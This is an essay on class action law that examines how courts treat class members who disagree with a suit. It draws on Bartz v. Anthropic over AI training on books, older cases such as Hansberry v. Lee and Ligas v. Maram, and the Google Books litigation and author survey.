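# Whose preferences count when representative litigation seeks to restrain an AI product

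## How one party comes to speak for many, and what a member who disagrees can do

In representative litigation, one person or organisation conducts a lawsuit on behalf of a larger group, most of whose members take no part. This lets people with small losses take on a large company together, and it settles in one case a dispute that might otherwise need thousands. It can also put someone on the plaintiffs' side of a lawsuit she would never have brought. This happens easily in suits against artificial intelligence products, because the people whose rights are at stake are often also users, and some of them like the product.

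Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, was among the authors represented in a lawsuit that began as an attack on something he welcomed, the use of his books to train AI. Three other writers had brought the suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on behalf of authors like him. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle it, and Kelly found four of his books on the list of affected works. In *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, on his blog, The Technium, he wrote that he felt honored and flattered, and that he might even pay to get his books into the training of the systems he uses every day. The settlement money was for Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate libraries, since the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was legal.

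### Who may act for whom

In an ordinary American lawsuit the judgment binds only the parties named in it. The main exception is the class action. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2018) explains that a few named plaintiffs sue for themselves and for everyone in a similar position, and the result binds the absent members too, even if the court never learns who they all are. The usual justification is that class actions make small claims worth bringing. If a company wrongs a million customers by $30 each, nobody will go to court alone, since, in the words of the former federal judge Richard Posner, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Together, the claims come to $30 million, and a lawyer will take the case. The small stakes also explain the main weakness of class actions. A member with $30 at stake has no reason to supervise the lawyer, and the lawyer typically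 chooses the named plaintiffs.

Other representatives get their authority in different ways. A union gets it from a majority of workers, and in the United States it then bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. A company's employees elect its works council, a body common in Germany and the Netherlands. The employer must consult the council on certain changes at work and sometimes obtain its consent. European Union law allows approved consumer associations to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without asking any consumers first. A US state attorney general, whom voters elect in 43 states, sues to enforce the state's laws. Residents do not join the suit and ordinarily cannot leave it.

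A dissenting member's options depend on the arrangement. A worker who dislikes what her union is doing can vote, but the contract it signs binds her unless she changes jobs. A consumer in an American class action over money can opt out of the case but has no vote on how it is run.

### The American rule, step by step

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 governs class actions in US federal courts. A case binds absent members only once a judge has certified it, meaning the judge has decided it may go forward on behalf of a class. Part (a) of the Rule, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), sets four conditions.

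The class must be so large that making everyone a party is impracticable. No fixed number applies, but courts strongly presume that 40 members are enough, according to *The Class Action Litigation Handbook* (Martin and Bogo-Ernst, 2026). The members must share a question of law or fact, and the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class's claims. The named plaintiffs must also "fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class". Lawyers call this last condition adequacy, and it is the natural place for a judge to consider members who do not want the suit to succeed. If interests within the class diverge, the judge can divide it into subclasses with separate lawyers.

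Commonality used to seem an easy requirement for a class action to meet. That changed with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), in which women who worked for the retailer alleged discrimination in pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million employees. Wal-Mart left those decisions largely to local managers, and the majority found no single question common to all of them. It gave little weight to some 120 sworn accounts, about one for every 12,500 members. Quoting a lower-court dissent, it said the women "have little in common but their sex and this lawsuit". That dissent also noted that some of them had thrived at the company. The justices treated this variety as a sign that the legal claims differed, and did not ask how many of the women objected to being represented.

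A class that meets the four conditions must also fit one of the types in part (b). A (b)(1) class covers cases where separate suits would put a defendant under contradictory orders or let early claimants exhaust a limited fund. An injunctive class, under (b)(2), seeks an order against conduct that applies to the whole group. A damages class, under (b)(3), mainly seeks money. Its plaintiffs must also show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is the best way to decide the dispute.

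Only members of a damages class have a right to leave. In *Wal-Mart* the plaintiffs had put claims for back pay into an injunctive class, and all nine justices agreed that this was wrong. An injunctive class exists for indivisible relief, meaning that a court can forbid the conduct toward everyone in the class or toward no one. If the order reaches every member anyway, a right to leave seems to have no purpose, so the Rule gives none and does not even require the court to tell members that the case exists. But a court can award money to one person and refuse it to another. If a woman lost a class claim for back pay, the loss might also block her own later suit for other damages, although she could never have opted out of the class. The justices therefore sent individual money claims to the damages class, where members get notice and may withdraw.

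The U.S. Supreme Court was not entirely comfortable with the first half of this reasoning. It wrote that the drafters presumably thought, "rightly or wrongly", that a compulsory class satisfied constitutional due process. It had held in *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985) that members must have notice and a chance to leave when a class sues predominantly for money damages. It has never extended that holding to classes that seek only an injunction.

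The right to leave is an opt-out, meaning that members are included unless they act. American law has also used opt-in, which includes only people who choose to join. Before 1966, one kind of class action, which lawyers called "spurious", bound only the named parties and those who came forward. The 1966 amendment reversed this, but federal wage law still requires a worker to give written consent before joining a colleague's overtime suit. A contented worker who ignores a letter about the suit protects her own claim under opt-in but becomes part of the case under opt-out.

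### When leaving does any good

Leaving a class protects a dissenting member only when the relief is divisible. Suppose an author is happy to have AI systems train on her novel, but the class asks a court to make the company delete members' books from its files. This relief is divisible because the company can delete one book and keep another, so if she leaves the class, her novel stays. If the class instead asks the court to make the company withdraw the product, she can still leave, but the withdrawal would take the product away from her along with everyone else.

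An indivisible remedy can have this effect even without a class. In *Opting Out of the Bartz v Anthropic*, Konrath (2026), a thriller writer, explains that he left the settlement because he thought it too weak. He wants an order halting the current version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, until the company can return to a version from before it trained on his books. He argues that his work can no more be separated from the model than a gene from a person. The ruling that training can be lawful makes such an order unlikely. But if a court granted it, one novelist's private suit would take the product away from Kelly and every other user, and none of Rule 23's safeguards would apply because there would be no class.

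Courts disagree about how strict the test of indivisibility is. Carroll (2019), in *Class Actions, Indivisibility, and Rule 23(b)(2)*, separates two versions. Endpoint indivisibility requires that the defendant be physically unable to change its conduct toward one member without changing it toward all. Foster children who ask a state to hire more caseworkers pass this test, since the state cannot both hire and not hire a caseworker. Detained immigrants who ask for bond hearings fail it, because the government could give a hearing to one and refuse the rest. Root-cause indivisibility requires only that the conduct be lawful toward everyone or unlawful toward everyone, so the detainees could pass. Carroll prefers the second version because the strict one would shut out much civil rights litigation and does not fit the desegregation suits on which the drafters modelled the Rule. Her historical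 argument is the stronger one, since a school board could have admitted one Black pupil and turned away the others, and those suits would therefore have failed the strict test.

Her version places some people in a class they cannot leave even though the remedy could go to members one at a time. How much this harms a member who disagrees depends on what the order requires. A detainee who wants no hearing can presumably decline his. Likewise, an order that a company must ask each user before training on that user's conversations covers every user, but a user who likes the practice can say yes. An order that forbids such training outright gives that user no choice. An injunction can therefore be worded to preserve a choice that the class rules do not provide.

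Some lower courts also require an injunctive class to be "cohesive", which makes differences among members a reason to refuse certification. A company can use this requirement to oppose a class by pointing to satisfied customers. The Supreme Court has never imposed it, and *Cohesive Class Actions* (2024), a law review article, argues that it is a mistake because it applies limits that belong to money claims and exaggerates the danger that an injunction suit will block members' later claims.

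### The options and their price

Opting out suits a member like Konrath, who wants to sue separately for more. It makes less sense for a member like Kelly, who would give up the money in exchange for the right to bring a lawsuit he does not want. Opting out can also affect other people. Under the terms in the Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Learn About Your Four Options and Due Dates*, an author who opted out removed the book for every other owner of rights in it, such as a publisher, and none of them could then be paid for it.

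An objector stays in the class and asks the court to reject or change a settlement. Any member may do this, even in an injunctive class, because the Rule requires notice to everyone the settlement would bind once the judge thinks approval is likely. The objection must give specific grounds and state whether it concerns the objector alone, part of the class or all of it. Objecting takes time and often a lawyer's fee, and if the judge approves the settlement, the objector is bound like everyone else. In the Anthropic case, objectors could still claim payment, but authors who had left the class could not object. The larger limit is that members can object only once there is a settlement, so a member who thinks the suit should never have started has no equivalent option at the beginning.

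A member who disagrees can try to intervene and become a party with her own lawyer. This option gives her the most influence but is by far the most expensive, and she generally has to persuade the judge that the existing parties do not already protect her interests. Rule 23 also allows, but does not require, the judge to invite members to say whether they consider the representation fair and adequate. This is the closest thing in the Rule to asking members what they think.

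A cheaper option for members who disagree is to be heard through a friend-of-the-court brief, without taking part in the case themselves. In August 2025 Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' organisation that favours wide access to its members' work, filed one in the Anthropic case with library associations and digital rights groups. Authors Alliance said that many of its members were probably in the class, and that rightsholders with opposing views should not co-opt the views of authors who support fair use. The brief supported Anthropic's request to appeal the class certification, but a court is free to ignore such a brief.

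Union members, employees with a works council, and voters in states that elect their attorney general can vote, while Rule 23 gives members of a class action no vote. Voting takes a few minutes, but the ballot is usually about who will represent the group or about a whole contract, and seldom about one disputed piece of software. The losing side is bound by the result until the next vote.

The remaining option is to do nothing, which is what most people do, whether or not they choose to. In an opt-out class, doing nothing counts as consent to be bound. An author who did nothing in the Anthropic settlement might be paid if a co-owner of the book filed a claim, might find that a co-owner had taken the book out of the settlement, or might get nothing and still lose the right to sue.

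### Three meanings of "what members want"

Much of the argument about these cases confuses a member's legal rights, interests and stated preferences. Her rights exist whether or not she cares about them. Her interests are whatever would in fact leave her better off, and her stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked. Kelly and Konrath held the same kind of right, a copyright in books on the same list. Kelly's interests are mixed, since they include a payment, a wider audience and a tool he relies on daily. The two men's preferences are nearly opposite. A representative could therefore enforce both men's rights perfectly while doing exactly what one of them had said he did not want.

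Class action law is built mainly around rights. The argument for keeping it that way is that a court can check a right, while preferences change with how the question is asked and what people know when they answer. On this view, a member who likes the practice loses nothing when others establish that it was unlawful, because she can still give permission afterwards.

Authors Alliance complained in its brief that the judge had certified a class covering some 7 million books without asking what the rightsholders' interests might be or whether they were likely to support the three named writers. It also argued that certification, by exposing Anthropic to potential damages in the tens of billions of dollars, would probably force the company to settle before any court finally resolved whether AI training is lawful.

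Which side is right depends largely on the remedy. If a win brings money, or a rule that the company must ask permission first, the contented author can still say yes, so her preference gives little reason to stop the case. If the court orders the product removed, or the company removes it out of fear, she loses something she valued, and giving permission afterwards will not bring it back.

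## Dissent inside a class before AI: covenants, school searches, drug prices and disability homes

Long before anyone sued over AI, judges had to decide what to do about class members who were content with the practice being challenged. They answered differently in four American cases, which concerned a racist agreement among Chicago landowners, drug searches in Texas schools, the price of a blood-pressure medicine, and Illinois institutions for people with disabilities.

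### Owners on both sides of a racial covenant

In 1937 Carl Hansberry bought a house in Woodlawn, then a white neighbourhood of Chicago. About 500 property owners there had agreed not to sell or rent to Black people or let them live in the area, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Such agreements, called restrictive covenants, appeared in deeds across the country at the time. Neighbours sued the Hansberrys to enforce this one.

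The family replied that the covenant had never taken effect, because it required signatures from the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage and the owners of only about 54 percent had signed. The neighbours answered that a court had already settled the matter. Some years earlier a landowner had sued to enforce the covenant on behalf of all the owners, and both sides had agreed, falsely, that the owners of 95 percent had signed. The Illinois courts held that this earlier judgment bound every owner in the area, and therefore Hansberry, who had bought from one of them.

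The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1940, in *Hansberry v. Lee*. The justices reasoned that one member of a class can represent another when all members have the same interest in the case. The Woodlawn owners did not, because they were "free alternatively either to assert rights or to challenge them", and someone who had chosen to enforce the covenant could not represent people who would rather resist it. Binding an opponent of the covenant to a judgment its supporters had won would deny him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

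In 1940 the justices did not say whether racial covenants were lawful, and they did not stop courts from enforcing them until 1948. *The Story of Hansberry* (Tidmarsh, 2004) describes the 1940 decision as a neutral procedural principle that let them avoid an untenable result without examining race directly. The decision is also narrower than it may look, because the plaintiff in the earlier lawsuit had claimed to represent owners who opposed the covenant while suing to take away their freedom to sell their houses to whomever they liked.

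### Students who approved of the dogs

The school district of Goose Creek, Texas, had a serious drug and alcohol problem and hired a security firm to bring in dogs. Without warning, Doberman pinschers and German shepherds sniffed lockers, cars and students. Heather Horton described a dog walking the aisles during her French exam. When a dog reacted to Sandra Sanchez, officials searched her purse and found a small bottle of perfume. The two girls and another student, Robby Horton, sued on behalf of all 15,400 students in the district.

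In *Horton v. Goose Creek Independent School District* (1982), the trial judge refused to certify the class and barely explained why. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, inferred that he was worried about students and parents who supported the searches. In November 1982 it ordered him to certify the class. It also ruled that letting dogs sniff students without individual suspicion broke the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but that letting them sniff lockers and parked cars did not.

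The district's only evidence of dissent was that other families had not complained. The judges did not require more proof, because they thought it obvious that some students might well approve of the searches. They held that such approval did not defeat the class. On their reading, *Hansberry* forbids binding people merely because someone in the same category has sued, but it does not require unanimity. They quoted the procedure scholar Charles Alan Wright, who had pointed out in 1969 that when a taxpayer sues to stop a public project, many other taxpayers always want it built. Courts had never treated that as a reason to reject the suit.

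*Hansberry* does require some protection for absent members. The trial judge could have posted a notice in the schools inviting students and parents who disagreed to take part. The Fifth Circuit thought even this unnecessary, because the school district had argued the dissenters' side vigorously. The district had also opposed class certification, so the judges saw almost no risk of collusion like that between the parties to the first Woodlawn lawsuit.

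The judges added that refusing to certify the class would have done little to help a student who liked the searches, because once a court had declared them unconstitutional for three students, the district would in practice have had to stop them for everyone. But they limited the class to the question of whether the searches were lawful. Students might also disagree about what the court should order, and the district could not speak for all of them on that question.

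A student who approved of the programme could presumably still agree to let a dog sniff her. She lost the searching of her classmates, which she may have valued but had no right to, so her objection is easier to override than a Woodlawn owner's. The weaker part of the reasoning is its reliance on the defendant to voice her objection, since that works only while the defendant keeps fighting the case.

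### Wholesalers who may have profited from high prices

Abbott Laboratories sold the drug terazosin under the brand name Hytrin, which brought in $540 million in 1998. That spring Abbott settled patent disputes with two makers of generic copies. Two regional wholesalers said these agreements kept the cheaper versions off the market until August 1999, when the agreements ended during a federal investigation. They sued for damages on behalf of every company that had bought Hytrin directly from Abbott in that period.

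Abbott replied that some members of the class had benefited from the arrangement. Three national wholesalers accounted for more than half of the claims, and they charged their customers a fixed percentage on top of cost. At a hypothetical 5 percent mark-up, a wholesaler earns $5 on a $100 order of the brand and $2 on a $40 order of the generic. Patients do not take more of a blood-pressure drug when it gets cheaper, so extra sales would not make up the difference. Some pharmacies also bought generics directly from the manufacturer instead of through wholesalers.

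In November 2003, the Eleventh Circuit set the certification aside in *Valley Drug Company v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* Other parties still argue about its test for a fundamental conflict. Minor differences within a class do not count, and the conflict must concern the specific issues in dispute. A conflict is fundamental when some members claim harm from the same conduct that benefited others. The plaintiffs must show that no such conflict exists, while the defendant need only show that one is possible.

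The plaintiffs had a good answer in *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision that lets a company that buys directly from an antitrust violator recover the full overcharge even if it passed the cost on to its own customers. The national wholesalers therefore had the same claim as the other class members, whether or not they had gained overall. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that they could sue but held that *Hanover Shoe* does not settle who may represent whom. It sent the case back so that the parties could investigate the wholesalers' profits. The trial court then refused to certify the class because the plaintiffs had not shown that the conflict was absent, as *In re Terazosin Hydrochloride Antitrust Litigation* records.

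This result is questionable because the agreements had already ended. The suit sought money for past purchases, and antitrust law triples such damages. A win would have paid the national wholesalers without taking back anything they had gained from the agreements. They might still have wanted such deals to stay legal, or wanted to stay on good terms with Abbott, but nobody had given the court evidence of either. The three companies had stayed out of the case or assigned their claims to others, and the judges treated this as a sign that the companies' interests differed from the plaintiffs'. But a company that transfers a claim is treating it as valuable. The better defence of the ruling is that it did these wholesalers little harm, because each was large enough to sue alone.

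Abbott, which had the most to lose from the class, warned that the class would be unfair to its members. Davis and Sorensen (2004), in *Chimerical Class Conflicts in Federal Antitrust Litigation*, compare this to a fox guarding a chicken house. A defendant gains from pointing out a conflict within the class when that shrinks its liability, but it gains from keeping quiet when it wants a settlement to bind as many people as possible.

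Other courts have been wary of the argument. When Abbott raised it in a later case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2008) cited the Supreme Court's warning that tracing an overcharge through a buyer's profits would be long, complicated and inconclusive. In 2012 the Third Circuit, in *In re K-Dur Antitrust Litigation*, upheld a similar class of drug purchasers because members who are all entitled to the overcharge have the same incentive to recover it. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2013 over a different antitrust question, and the Third Circuit then reinstated its ruling on the class.

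### Families who did not want the homes to shrink

In July 2005 nine people with developmental disabilities sued Illinois officials because the state would pay for their care only in large institutions. They relied on *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer care in the community when professionals consider it appropriate, the person does not oppose it, and the state can reasonably provide it, given its resources and the needs of other disabled people.

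Many families were content with the institutions, and some asked to join *Ligas v. Maram* as parties. Judge James Holderman refused in December 2005, finding that their rights were not at issue. The class definition helps to explain his view. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the class he certified in March 2006 covered only people who could live in the community and "would not oppose community placement", which excluded anyone who wanted to stay where they were.

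The settlement that the plaintiffs and the state proposed in November 2008 dropped that condition. Its class included everyone in private institutions with nine or more residents who could live in the community with suitable support, along with people at home who were at risk of entering an institution. The settlement also required the state to cut the institutions' capacity as residents moved out. The two sides later dropped that requirement, but a lawyer for the state told the judge that Illinois intended to reduce capacity anyway.

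The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois counted more than 2,500 written objections in *Ligas v. Maram* (2009). About 240 people attended the hearing on 1 July 2009, and 34 class members or guardians spoke. *Illinois Times* reported that about 6,000 people lived in the state's larger private institutions. That would make roughly four objections for every ten residents, but relatives and guardians wrote many of them, and the class also included people living at home. Opposition was widespread, but the count cannot show what share of the residents themselves objected, or what those who could not speak for themselves would have said.

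On 7 July 2009 Holderman rejected the settlement and decertified the class, relying on commonality and typicality rather than adequacy. He found that people who wanted to move and people who did not had too little in common, and that the named plaintiffs' claims were not typical of both. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they sought a "right to choose", but many families feared that the settlement the lawyers had negotiated would take a choice away.

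The plaintiffs then redrew the class to cover only people who had asked for community services. In April 2010 about 2,000 of the earlier objectors applied to join the case, and this time the judge let them in. The state said it had taken great pains to protect them, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois replied, "Protecting an interest is not the same as representing it." The Fifth Circuit had trusted a school district to represent satisfied students because the district was fighting the suit. Illinois had stopped fighting, so no party was arguing for the families.

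The way the parties were finding out who wanted to move was a second problem. They had sent people forms to return as proof that they had requested community services. One form went to a person who had already objected, and the objectors' lawyers said that some recipients feared losing their benefits if they did not return theirs. A returned form might therefore reflect that fear more than a wish to move.

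The parties and the families negotiated a new agreement, which Holderman approved on 15 June 2011. The *Consent Decree* (2011) in effect made membership opt-in by limiting the class to adults for whom the state has a current record of a request for community services, made by them or their guardians. The state must treat the 2009 objectors as having withdrawn any earlier request. A member can leave by stating in writing that she does not want the services. The state must also keep institutions available as a choice and base each person's funding on need, wherever that person lives.

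The case still affected the dissenters after they left the class. During a budget crisis in 2015, the state comptroller planned to pay only for services to class members. Many providers served both groups, so the plan endangered services for both, and the new judge, Sharon Johnson Coleman, ordered the state to keep paying for everyone. In 2017 the plaintiffs and the families who had once opposed them jointly asked the court to enforce the decree, because the state paid providers too little, and Coleman agreed. With their homes no longer under threat, the families wanted much the same things the plaintiffs did. The state has still not fully complied, according to the Ligas Court Monitor's *2025 Ligas Consent Decree Annual Report* (2026).

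Mass objection does not always have this effect. In Massachusetts, parents of residents at a facility in Groton asked a judge to undo a class certified in 1999, arguing that their relatives were more severely disabled than the other members and would not benefit from leaving. The judge refused and approved the settlement, and on appeal the First Circuit called their challenge to the certification untimely. In a similar Ohio suit, the parties kept the settlement but changed its terms after people outside the class raised concerns about choice and about funding for institutions, according to Disability Rights Ohio's *Plaintiffs' Post-Hearing Brief in Support of Final Approval* (2020).

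### Opinion against profit: does the distinction hold?

Together, the cases suggest, as a working rule, that disagreement among members rarely defeats a class by itself, but that it sometimes fails when some members benefit economically from the challenged practice. The rule has some merit because a judge can check a wholesaler's accounts, whereas almost any defendant can assert that some people like what it does.

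But it has exceptions in both directions. In *East Texas Motor Freight v. Rodriguez* (1977), members of the union local had voted down the relief the plaintiffs wanted, and the Supreme Court counted that against the class. In a 1976 case about a security deposit in Oklahoma City public housing, the appeals court refused the class after the landlord showed that many tenants thought the deposit would make their neighbours take better care of their homes. The Fifth Circuit listed both decisions in *Horton* and cited courts that had refused certification on only a realistic possibility of conflict. On the other side, the Third Circuit upheld a class in which some members may have profited, while objections from the Illinois families, who had made no profit, undid a class.

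As with the contented authors, a better guide is what a win would take from the dissenting member and whether she was entitled to keep it. The Woodlawn owner would have lost his freedom to sell. The Illinois resident risked losing a place in an institution, and the *Olmstead* justices had stressed that disability law did not require states to close institutions to people who could not manage in the community. The Goose Creek student would have lost only the searches of other people. By this measure, *Valley Drug* was wrongly decided, because the national wholesalers stood to collect money and give up nothing.

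A judge usually decides whether to certify a class before anyone knows the remedy. On paper, nobody in the 2006 Illinois class was there against their will. The conflict arose two years later, when the lawyers wrote a settlement for a larger group. A judge who checks for dissent only at the start will miss this kind of conflict. Rule 23 lets a judge review the class later, but somebody has to raise the problem with the judge.

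### Bell, Rhode and the dissenter's veto

Derrick Bell had supervised school desegregation suits for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the leading litigator in the field. In *Serving Two Masters* (1976) he argued that the lawyers had become committed to racial balance, usually achieved by busing children to other schools, when many Black parents had come to care more about the quality of teaching. In Boston a coalition of Black community groups asked that any desegregation plan be judged by whether their children learned more. In Atlanta the local NAACP accepted a plan with little busing in return for Black leadership of the school system, and the national organisation disowned the deal.

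Bell did not accuse the lawyers of bad faith. They believed in integration, as did the donors who paid for the work, but the parents could neither fire them nor change their instructions. The parents' objections are also harder to discount than those of the students who liked the dogs, because the parents had suffered the violation and wanted a court to put it right. They disputed the remedy, and a lawyer who picks the remedy for them is making a decision that ordinarily belongs to the client.

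Deborah Rhode's *Class Conflicts in Class Actions* (1982) extended the criticism of class lawyers to named plaintiffs, defendants and judges. She argued that the system relies on people to reveal disagreement within the class when they usually do better by hiding it. Class lawyers who reveal it risk losing certification or a settlement, and named plaintiffs often follow their lawyers. Defendants raise the subject when it suits them, and a busy judge has little reason to look for disagreement in a case that is about to settle. Rhode was sceptical of simple cures, since members who come to a hearing may be unrepresentative and a vote may rest on poor information. She mainly proposed a more modest step, requiring class lawyers to tell the court what contact they had had with members and what disagreement they had found.

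The usual reply is that dissenters must not have a veto, and Wright's taxpayers show why. If one contented member could stop a suit, a right would go unenforced wherever some of its holders did not mind losing it, and a defendant could defeat almost any class by finding a few happy customers. One parent's wish to keep her child in a segregated school cannot settle what the state owes other children, and even a large majority should not be able to give up a minority's rights.

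Even when an injunction won by one plaintiff would stop a practice for everyone, a class can keep the case alive after the people who started it have left. By the time the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Horton*, two of the three students had presumably graduated and the third was in her second-to-last year. After Holderman decertified the Illinois class, its lawyers pointed out that nothing had changed for the people waiting to leave institutions. The ACLU of Illinois (2009) quoted them as saying that Illinois was still last among the states in serving people with developmental disabilities in small community settings.

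The reply works well against a company in Abbott's position, which wanted to get rid of the class. It does not address Bell's or Rhode's concerns, because neither asked for a veto. Bell wanted clients to have a say in the remedy, and the Fifth Circuit left room for that by certifying the Goose Creek class on liability alone. Rhode wanted judges to learn about disagreement early enough to act on it.

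The Illinois case supports her. In January 2006, a month after turning the families away, Holderman also refused to let residents of one institution file a friend-of-the-court brief on certification, because the class was to exclude anyone who opposed moving. As a result, nobody in the case was responsible for noticing when the settlement dropped that limit. The objections all came at the end, the agreement collapsed, and people who had asked to leave institutions in 2005 waited until 2011 for a decree.

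## Authors who liked being scanned: Google Books

In 2004 Google began scanning books from large research libraries, including those of Harvard, Stanford and the University of Michigan. By 2012 it had copied about 20 million. Anyone could type a phrase into Google Books and get a list of the books that contained it, with links to shops and libraries. For many books the user also saw up to three "snippets", each about an eighth of a page. Google copied whole books, at least four million of them still in copyright, without asking the copyright owners. Although Google Books was a search tool and did not write anything itself, the lawsuit over that copying is now a leading precedent for suits about training AI on books.

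The Authors Guild, an association of more than 8,500 published authors, sued in September 2005 together with individual writers. The case eventually had three named plaintiffs: Betty Miles, who wrote children's books, Joseph Goulden, who wrote non-fiction, and Jim Bouton, who wrote the baseball book *Ball Four*. The plaintiffs wanted a court order against the copying, as well as damages, which they later set at $750 a book. Google's *Brief for Appellant* (2012) quotes the Guild telling its members in 2004 that Google's service would "likely prove to be useful in promoting certain titles". The Guild therefore knew before it sued why some authors would be content, but it was not contradicting itself, because an author can welcome publicity and still expect Google to ask first.

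### A settlement attacked from both sides

In October 2008 the parties proposed a settlement, which they revised in November 2009. Google would pay at least $45 million for the scanning it had already done, with a minimum of $60 a book. It could then go beyond snippets and sell online access to whole out-of-print books, passing 63 percent of the revenue to the copyright owners. An owner could withdraw a book at any time, but doing nothing would have given Google a licence to sell it.

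The parties sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages. About 6,800 class members opted out, and the court received about 500 submissions, the vast majority of them objections. These figures come from Judge Denny Chin's opinion on the settlement, reprinted in the Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015). The plaintiffs' lawyers said that 500 was a small number for a class of hundreds of thousands or even millions. Chin thought the number of opt-outs was extremely high. There was about one opt-out for every 185 notices, but some notices went to associations, and nobody knows how many of the people who did nothing had read theirs.

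Some objectors wanted less access to their books. A British author told the judge, "I do not want my books to be digitized." A 79-year-old nature writer feared that others would use her work to vilify the wildlife she had spent her life defending. Academic authors led by Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, wanted more access. They were concerned about "orphan" books, whose owners nobody could find and which only Google could have sold. Many academics would have preferred to make these books free to everyone. Samuelson wrote that academic authors were committed to maximising access to knowledge, while the Guild and the publishers' association were committed to maximising profits. So neither the 6,800 nor the 500 is a count of authors who disliked scanning.

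Chin rejected the settlement on 22 March 2011, mainly because the suit concerned scanning and snippets, while the settlement would have set up a future business in whole books. He also found that the named plaintiffs had not adequately represented at least some class members, including the academic authors. In most class actions a silent member gives up a claim for past harm, but here her silence would also have given Google a right to use her work in the future. Neither side had much incentive to look for the owners most at risk, those who never came forward, because Google could sell the books they left unclaimed.

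### What 880 authors told Google

Talks on a new settlement failed, and in December 2011 the three authors asked Chin to certify a damages class of American authors whose books Google had scanned. When Google wanted the earlier settlement approved, it had argued that unhappy authors could opt out. Now it argued that the class was too divided to certify, and it later argued that opting out would not protect the authors who liked Google Books. Davis and Sorensen had described the same incentives among antitrust defendants.

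Google's main evidence was a survey of authors, which cost $100,000 according to *GBS* (2012) on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, Laboratorium. Hal Poret, Google's expert, started from a list of more than 142,000 living American authors. The pollsters tried to reach 10,294 of them by telephone and 4,962 by email, and 880 answered. The survey was double-blind, meaning neither the interviewers nor the respondents knew who had commissioned it. Authors first received a short explanation of Google Books, including the three-snippet limit. They then said whether they approved of Google scanning their books for this purpose, and how they thought it affected their finances and demand for their books.

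| Subject of the question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning their books for search and snippets | 58% approved | 14% objected | 28% |
| Demand for their books | 45% saw an increase | 4% saw a decrease | 51% |
| Their finances in general | 19% saw a benefit | 8% saw harm | 74% |

The figures in the briefs differ by a point or two. Google elsewhere put the objectors at 15 percent, and the plaintiffs counted 56 percent who approved and 17.6 percent who saw a financial benefit.

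Google relied on *Valley Drug*, the drug wholesalers' case, where some class members may have profited from the challenged conduct. On that test, the 19 percent who thought they gained financially matter more than the 58 percent who approved, but even they had only given an opinion about their finances. A judge could have checked the wholesalers' accounts. According to the Authors Guild's *Brief for Appellees* (2013), Google admitted that it had no idea whether its snippets had led to the sale of a single book.

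### The plaintiffs' attack on the method

The plaintiffs first objected that fewer than 6 percent of the authors the pollsters tried to reach had answered. A random sample of 880 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that figure applies here only if the authors who answered resemble those who did not.

Their more serious complaint was that the pollsters had not told respondents that the judge had rejected the settlement, that Google was scanning without permission or payment, or that there was a lawsuit in which they might claim damages. The notices about the settlement had twice told authors that Google would pay them. When the pollsters asked what Google Books was, one author answered, "I guess it's sort of a kindle". Others thought that it covered only books out of copyright, or that it paid royalties.

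Google's lawyers answered in the *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2013) that these replies came before the explanation, which distinguished snippets from the longer extracts that Google showed with an owner's permission. They added that approval was 69 percent among authors who knew the tool well and 56 percent among those who knew nothing about it, which weakens the claim that approval came from confusion. But authors who knew the tool well had probably been using it, which suggests they already liked it. The 56 percent who approved without knowing the tool had just learned about it from a description written for Google's side of the case.

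The plaintiffs also said that the survey's description understated how much Google displayed. By searching repeatedly for different words, one user saw about 37 snippets of *Ball Four*, more than 1,900 words in all. The plaintiffs calculated that about 78 percent of each book was available to someone who kept searching. Google replied that only a person who already had the text could do this, and that it would be pointless. This is a minor criticism of the survey, since few authors would have changed their answer because of such an unusual reader.

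The plaintiffs' broadest objection was that "a federal lawsuit is not a referendum". But courts had considered surveys of class members before, with mixed results. In a 1999 Virginia case, *Alston v. Virginia High School League*, girls objected to the seasons in which their schools scheduled girls' sports. The league surveyed female athletes about specific proposals to change the seasons, after showing the questions to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Most of the athletes wanted to keep the existing seasons, and the judge refused to certify the class. In 2007 an Indiana judge rejected a survey in which 52 percent of FedEx drivers said they preferred to be independent contractors, the status the plaintiffs were challenging. He called the question meaningless because it did not ask what remedy the drivers would want if FedEx lost.

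Other judges have relied on sworn statements from class members. A Vermont court considered statements from about two dozen dairy farmers when deciding whether a class suing milk cooperatives was too divided. It certified a modified class in 2012 and said that farmers who liked an illegal practice could not complain if the court stopped it.

Google's survey was more like the one in the FedEx case, because it asked authors what they thought of a product, not how they wanted the suit to end. Google conceded in its reply brief that many authors might welcome a result in which Google Books continued unchanged and each of them received $750 a book. An author who wanted that would have counted among the 58 percent but had good reason to stay in the class. A better survey would have let her choose between that outcome, one in which Google had to ask permission first, and one in which the snippets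 disappeared. The plaintiffs had the burden of showing that they were adequate representatives, and they could have put these questions to the Guild's own members, but, as Google pointed out, they never asked.

### Why Judge Chin certified the class anyway

Chin (2012), in *The American Society of Media Photographers, Inc. et al v. Google, Inc*, approved the class on 31 May, and the formal order followed on 11 June. He accepted that the three authors could represent the other members because they all had the same copyright claim and the three authors' arguments would not weaken anyone else's. The settlement was different because silent members would have lost future rights under it. Chin held that the class did not fail merely because some members "may prefer to leave the alleged violation of their rights unremedied". He noted that the survey had not asked whether authors wanted to join a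 suit that might bring them damages, and said in a footnote that any author with different interests could opt out.

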